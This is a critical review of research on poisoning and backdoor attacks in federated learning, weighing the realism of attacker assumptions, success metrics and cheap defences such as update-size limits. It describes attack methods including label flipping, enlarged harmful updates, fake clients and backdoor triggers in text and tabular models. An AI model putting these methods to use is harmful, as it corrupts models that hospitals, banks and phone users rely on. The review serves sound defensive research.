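In most of Khan and colleagues' tests, the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients, whatever the dataset. Two other studies also make the attacker's circumstances more realistic: *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which tested untargeted attacks, and a study by Chen and colleagues, which tested backdoors. Both conclude that earlier papers overstated the danger. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good for large federations of phones where the server limits the size of updates, but much weaker for servers that simply average the updates and for federations of a few hospitals or banks.

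### Who could poison a federation of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify an untargeted attacker by whether the attacker alters a client's data or its update, whether the attacker can see the global model, and whether the attacker adapts during training or acts once beforehand. They consider only two of the eight possible combinations practical.

The first attacker corrupts the data once and never sees the model. Someone could do this by typing nonsense on their own phone. The phone receives the model being trained, but the attacker would have to break into the device to read it, and can't observe its predictions because the phone uses a different model for those. The second attacker breaks into phones, reads the model and writes a new harmful update whenever the server picks one of them. Someone with that much access has no reason to only corrupt data or to attack only once.

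The table compares the conditions in earlier work on untargeted attacks with those that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

| Condition | Earlier papers | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients picked each round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious clients that alter data | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% |
| Malicious clients that alter updates | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.01% |
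| Poisoned examples per malicious client | About as many as an honest client has | Up to 100 times as many |

The limits on malicious clients come from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew a real system well, but outsiders can't check the figures.

The argument from cost is more persuasive. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid Android's security checks and keep up with changes to the app. Someone who managed all this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An employee of the app's maker could reach many more phones,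 but would probably control the server too.

### Plain averaging survives only by one measure

Shejwalkar and colleagues divided FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a table of 197,324 shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the others. Data poisoners flipped the labels on their examples and made noisy copies to increase the effect. Model poisoners trained the model to raise its loss, then enlarged the update. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging.

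| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that plain averaging is "highly robust", contrary to earlier claims that one malicious client could stop the model from learning. But a loss of nine or ten points is not small, and the paper describes a fall on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a real service. The FEMNIST figures also conflict, since the results section gives a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, while the introduction implies 2 and 10.

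The way they measure accuracy is a bigger problem. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies the harmful update by a number such as 10²⁰, and they note that the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one malicious client. The highest accuracy therefore normally comes from an earlier round. On FEMNIST, the server picks clients 25,000 times over 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, it should pick a malicious client two or three times. It would avoid them all in only about one run in ten, and in the other runs the final model would probably be useless.

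A server that tests every version of the model could go back to the best one, but then the protection would come from the testing. Larger rounds would make matters worse. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round and 0.01% of phones are malicious, about one round in ten includes a malicious one, so the attack would typically succeed within the first ten or so rounds, when the model has barely started to learn.

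### Cheap defences against untargeted attacks

The results for simple defences are much stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a limit on update size, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. At the shares of malicious clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% malicious clients, most losses stayed below one point. The attacker knew the server's rule, including the size limit, and trained within that limit.

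They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending harmful updates, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than five points with the size limit. The size limit also takes only about as much computation as averaging, while the work for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in the round.

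The paper also recommends capping the number of examples each client can train on. The app could enforce the cap, because an attacker who only poisons data doesn't alter the app. The evidence for how much this would help is inconsistent. The paper calls the effect of data poisoning on FEMNIST negligible even when malicious clients have 1,000 times the usual amount of data, but its results section reports a 5-point loss with roughly that amount.

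None of this shows that a size limit stops backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant one despite the best available defences.

### Backdoors with uneven clients

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks, including split triggers, rare inputs, model replacement and Neurotoxin. They used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST for images, AGNews (news stories) and IMDB (film reviews) for text, and Purchase100 (the same shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital records) for tables. Only four of the attacks could run on text and tables. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round and used FedAvg with no defence.

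In the "practical" setting, clients had different mixes of classes, slower devices did less training, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to report. In the "ideal" setting, all clients had equally good devices and connections, and their data was similar except in FEMNIST, which remained divided by writer. The practical setting was still fairly gentle. It used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, which *DOPA* (2025), a paper on a newer backdoor, calls mild. Most clients' devices and connections were also much closer to the best conditions than to the worst.

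Backdoor papers often report the success rate in the final round, which can be misleading if the rate goes up and down. Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last tenth of training and measure how much it varies:

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} a_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\left(a_t - \text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

$R$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth and $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$. BSV stands for backdoor specificity variance, though the square root makes it a standard deviation. (The paper's published formula sums one more round than it divides by, so over 500 rounds a perfect attack would score 102%.) Suppose the rates in five rounds are 95%, 20%, 90%, 15% and 80%. The final round gives 80%, but BSA is 60% and BSV is 35 percentage points. The paper calculates the same two figures for main-task accuracy, to show whether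 the attack does visible damage.

In the ideal setting, several attacks had success rates close to 100% on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended much more on the dataset. Several backdoors still did well on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. On Texas100, the rare-input backdoor worked consistently, while split triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, the split trigger did well at one share, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Success rates varied widely from round to round on both image datasets and both tabular datasets.

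Chen and colleagues are most concerned about attacks that combine a high average success rate with little loss of accuracy, such as the rare-input backdoor on Texas100 and the stronger attacks on text. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would not have shown how poorly some of these attacks work on tabular data. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 is the dataset used most often in the backdoor attacks it reviews.

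More malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable in practice, but it may partly be due to chance. At 1% there is only one malicious client, so its particular data could strongly affect the result. BSV can't show how much is due to chance because it measures variation between rounds, not between repeated runs. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which studies federations whose members hold different facts about the same people, reports that an attack can succeed with one random seed and fail with another.

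Model replacement unsurprisingly did poorly, because Chen and colleagues excluded enlarged updates, the main part of that attack. Their reasons were that enlarged updates can damage accuracy and that a server that sees individual updates could detect them. But the server in these tests made no checks, and enlarged updates worked almost perfectly against plain averaging in Dao and colleagues' tests. Excluding them therefore makes an undefended server look safer than it is.

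This version of the paper omits results for untargeted attacks, although the team's software includes such attacks, so it can't confirm or contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings. It leaves privacy attacks such as gradient inversion to future work. It also presents most results as plots and doesn't specify the triggers, the target labels or the share of examples poisoned.

### How often malicious clients take part

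Chen and colleagues argue that random selection makes sustained attacks "almost impossible". If the server picks 10% of clients each round, they calculate, an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. This is correct for one particular client in five particular consecutive rounds. But their own tests include up to ten malicious clients, and the attack can continue as long as the server picks any of them. With ten malicious clients among 100, the chance that a round includes at least one is

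$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13%, which is more than 13,000 times their figure. The attacker also doesn't need the streak to start in a particular round. On average, the first run of five such rounds would end after about 20 rounds, and the image experiments lasted 2,000.

They also calculate that an attacker needs 71 of 100 clients to have at least four selected in a round 99% of the time. The exact number is 69, because the server can't pick the same client twice in a round, but whether the attacker needs four at once matters more. Split triggers benefit from having four at once, but with ten malicious clients, at least four appear together in only about 0.8% of rounds, or roughly 16 rounds in 2,000. Random selection is therefore a serious obstacle to that attack but a minor one for a group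 whose members all use the same complete trigger.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two settings comes from participation. The paper defines the ideal setting only by its data, devices and connections. If malicious clients took part at random in both settings, the comparison shows the effect of differences among clients but not of random selection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested attackers who could act only when the server picked them, so random selection was not new either.

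A small simulated federation favours the attacker. One malicious client among 100 takes part in about 200 of 2,000 rounds, while a phone among millions may take part once. A malicious share of 1% to 10% is also between 10 and 1,000 times the limits Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. In their calculations, Chen and colleagues underestimate how often their simulated attackers take part, but these attackers probably still take part more often than an attacker could in a large phone application.

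### Small federations, single successes and newer attacks

Random client selection does not protect a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning by customers or patients of 50 organisations and found no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning by an organisation. They argue that it is unlikely because members sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution, and because data breaches are usually too brief for an attacker to change an organisation's systems.

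These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't limit the damage an attack would do. A brief break-in could also be enough, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round, and an attacker inside a hospital could wait until training was nearly finished.

They also argue that nobody can ensure that millions of participants are all honest. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of phones are malicious, a malicious phone takes part about every 200 rounds, or 50 times in a training run of 10,000 rounds. That gives an attacker who needs only one success many chances. A size limit would block the usual one-round attack, so the attacker would need smaller updates and more rounds. In *Attack of the Tails*, rare-input backdoors got past size limits with an attacker in every tenth round, which is 20 times as often, so that result doesn't show whether such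 an attack would work at one round in 200.

The cost of breaking into phones may not matter if an attacker can create fake clients instead. *MPAF* (2022) describes an untargeted attack by fake clients, which cost much less than compromised ones and need no real training data. In each round, they push the global model towards a base model the attacker has chosen. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already blocks fake accounts, and say that a company that can't block them should fix that before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means their low shares of malicious clients depend on a separate defence.

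Attacks have also changed since Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their tests. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) explains that earlier untargeted attacks partly cancelled out because their harmful updates pointed in different directions in different rounds. Its attack, PoisonedFL, keeps a consistent direction and adjusts the size of its updates, and it needs no information about honest clients or the server's defence. Simple defences may therefore not keep losses as small against PoisonedFL as they did in those tests.

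Newer backdoors are also designed to work with fewer malicious clients. *DOPA* is designed for a single malicious client in a federation of 100, with ten clients picked per round. However, its tests measure success only in the ten rounds after the attack, too few to show that the backdoor lasts. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports strong results on Tiny ImageNet with 10% malicious clients and calls the backdoor "effectively irreversible" above a small threshold. But 10% is the lowest share in that test, so the test doesn't show that the threshold is low enough to matter for phones.

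### Defences that platforms offer

Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three are listed with a defence against poisoning: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower. The other 11 include Google's TensorFlow Federated, Microsoft's FLUTE and WeBank's FATE.

The table below compares this list with the accuracy Shejwalkar and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clients with uneven data and no attacks.

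| Method | Accuracy without attack | Platforms that name it, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 14 |
| Limit on update size | 86.6% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 0 |
| Median | 84.2% | 0 |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 2 |
| Krum | 46.9% | 3 |

The two defences on the list are the least accurate in the table. An operator who tried Krum and saw accuracy fall by 40 points would have good reason to go back to plain averaging. The method that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, which takes little computation, isn't on the list. It may be available under another name, because 12 of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, which usually involves limiting the size of each update before adding noise.

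The list is also incomplete. It gives no defence for FedML, citing a 2020 paper, but *FedMLSecurity* (2023) describes FedMLDefender, a part of the FedML library that implements defences. Han and colleagues describe the same work under its later name, FedSecurity. Correcting that entry raises the total from three platforms to four. The evidence on IBM also conflicts. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 IBM white paper for a platform that offers Krum, while Shejwalkar and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that real applications use only averaging.

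Both statements could be true, since a platform can offer a defence that no application uses. Researchers can also get defences from libraries such as *ByzFL* (2025), which provides robust aggregation methods and configurable attacks for experiments. A list of platform features therefore shows which defences are easy to adopt, but not which ones protect the models people use.
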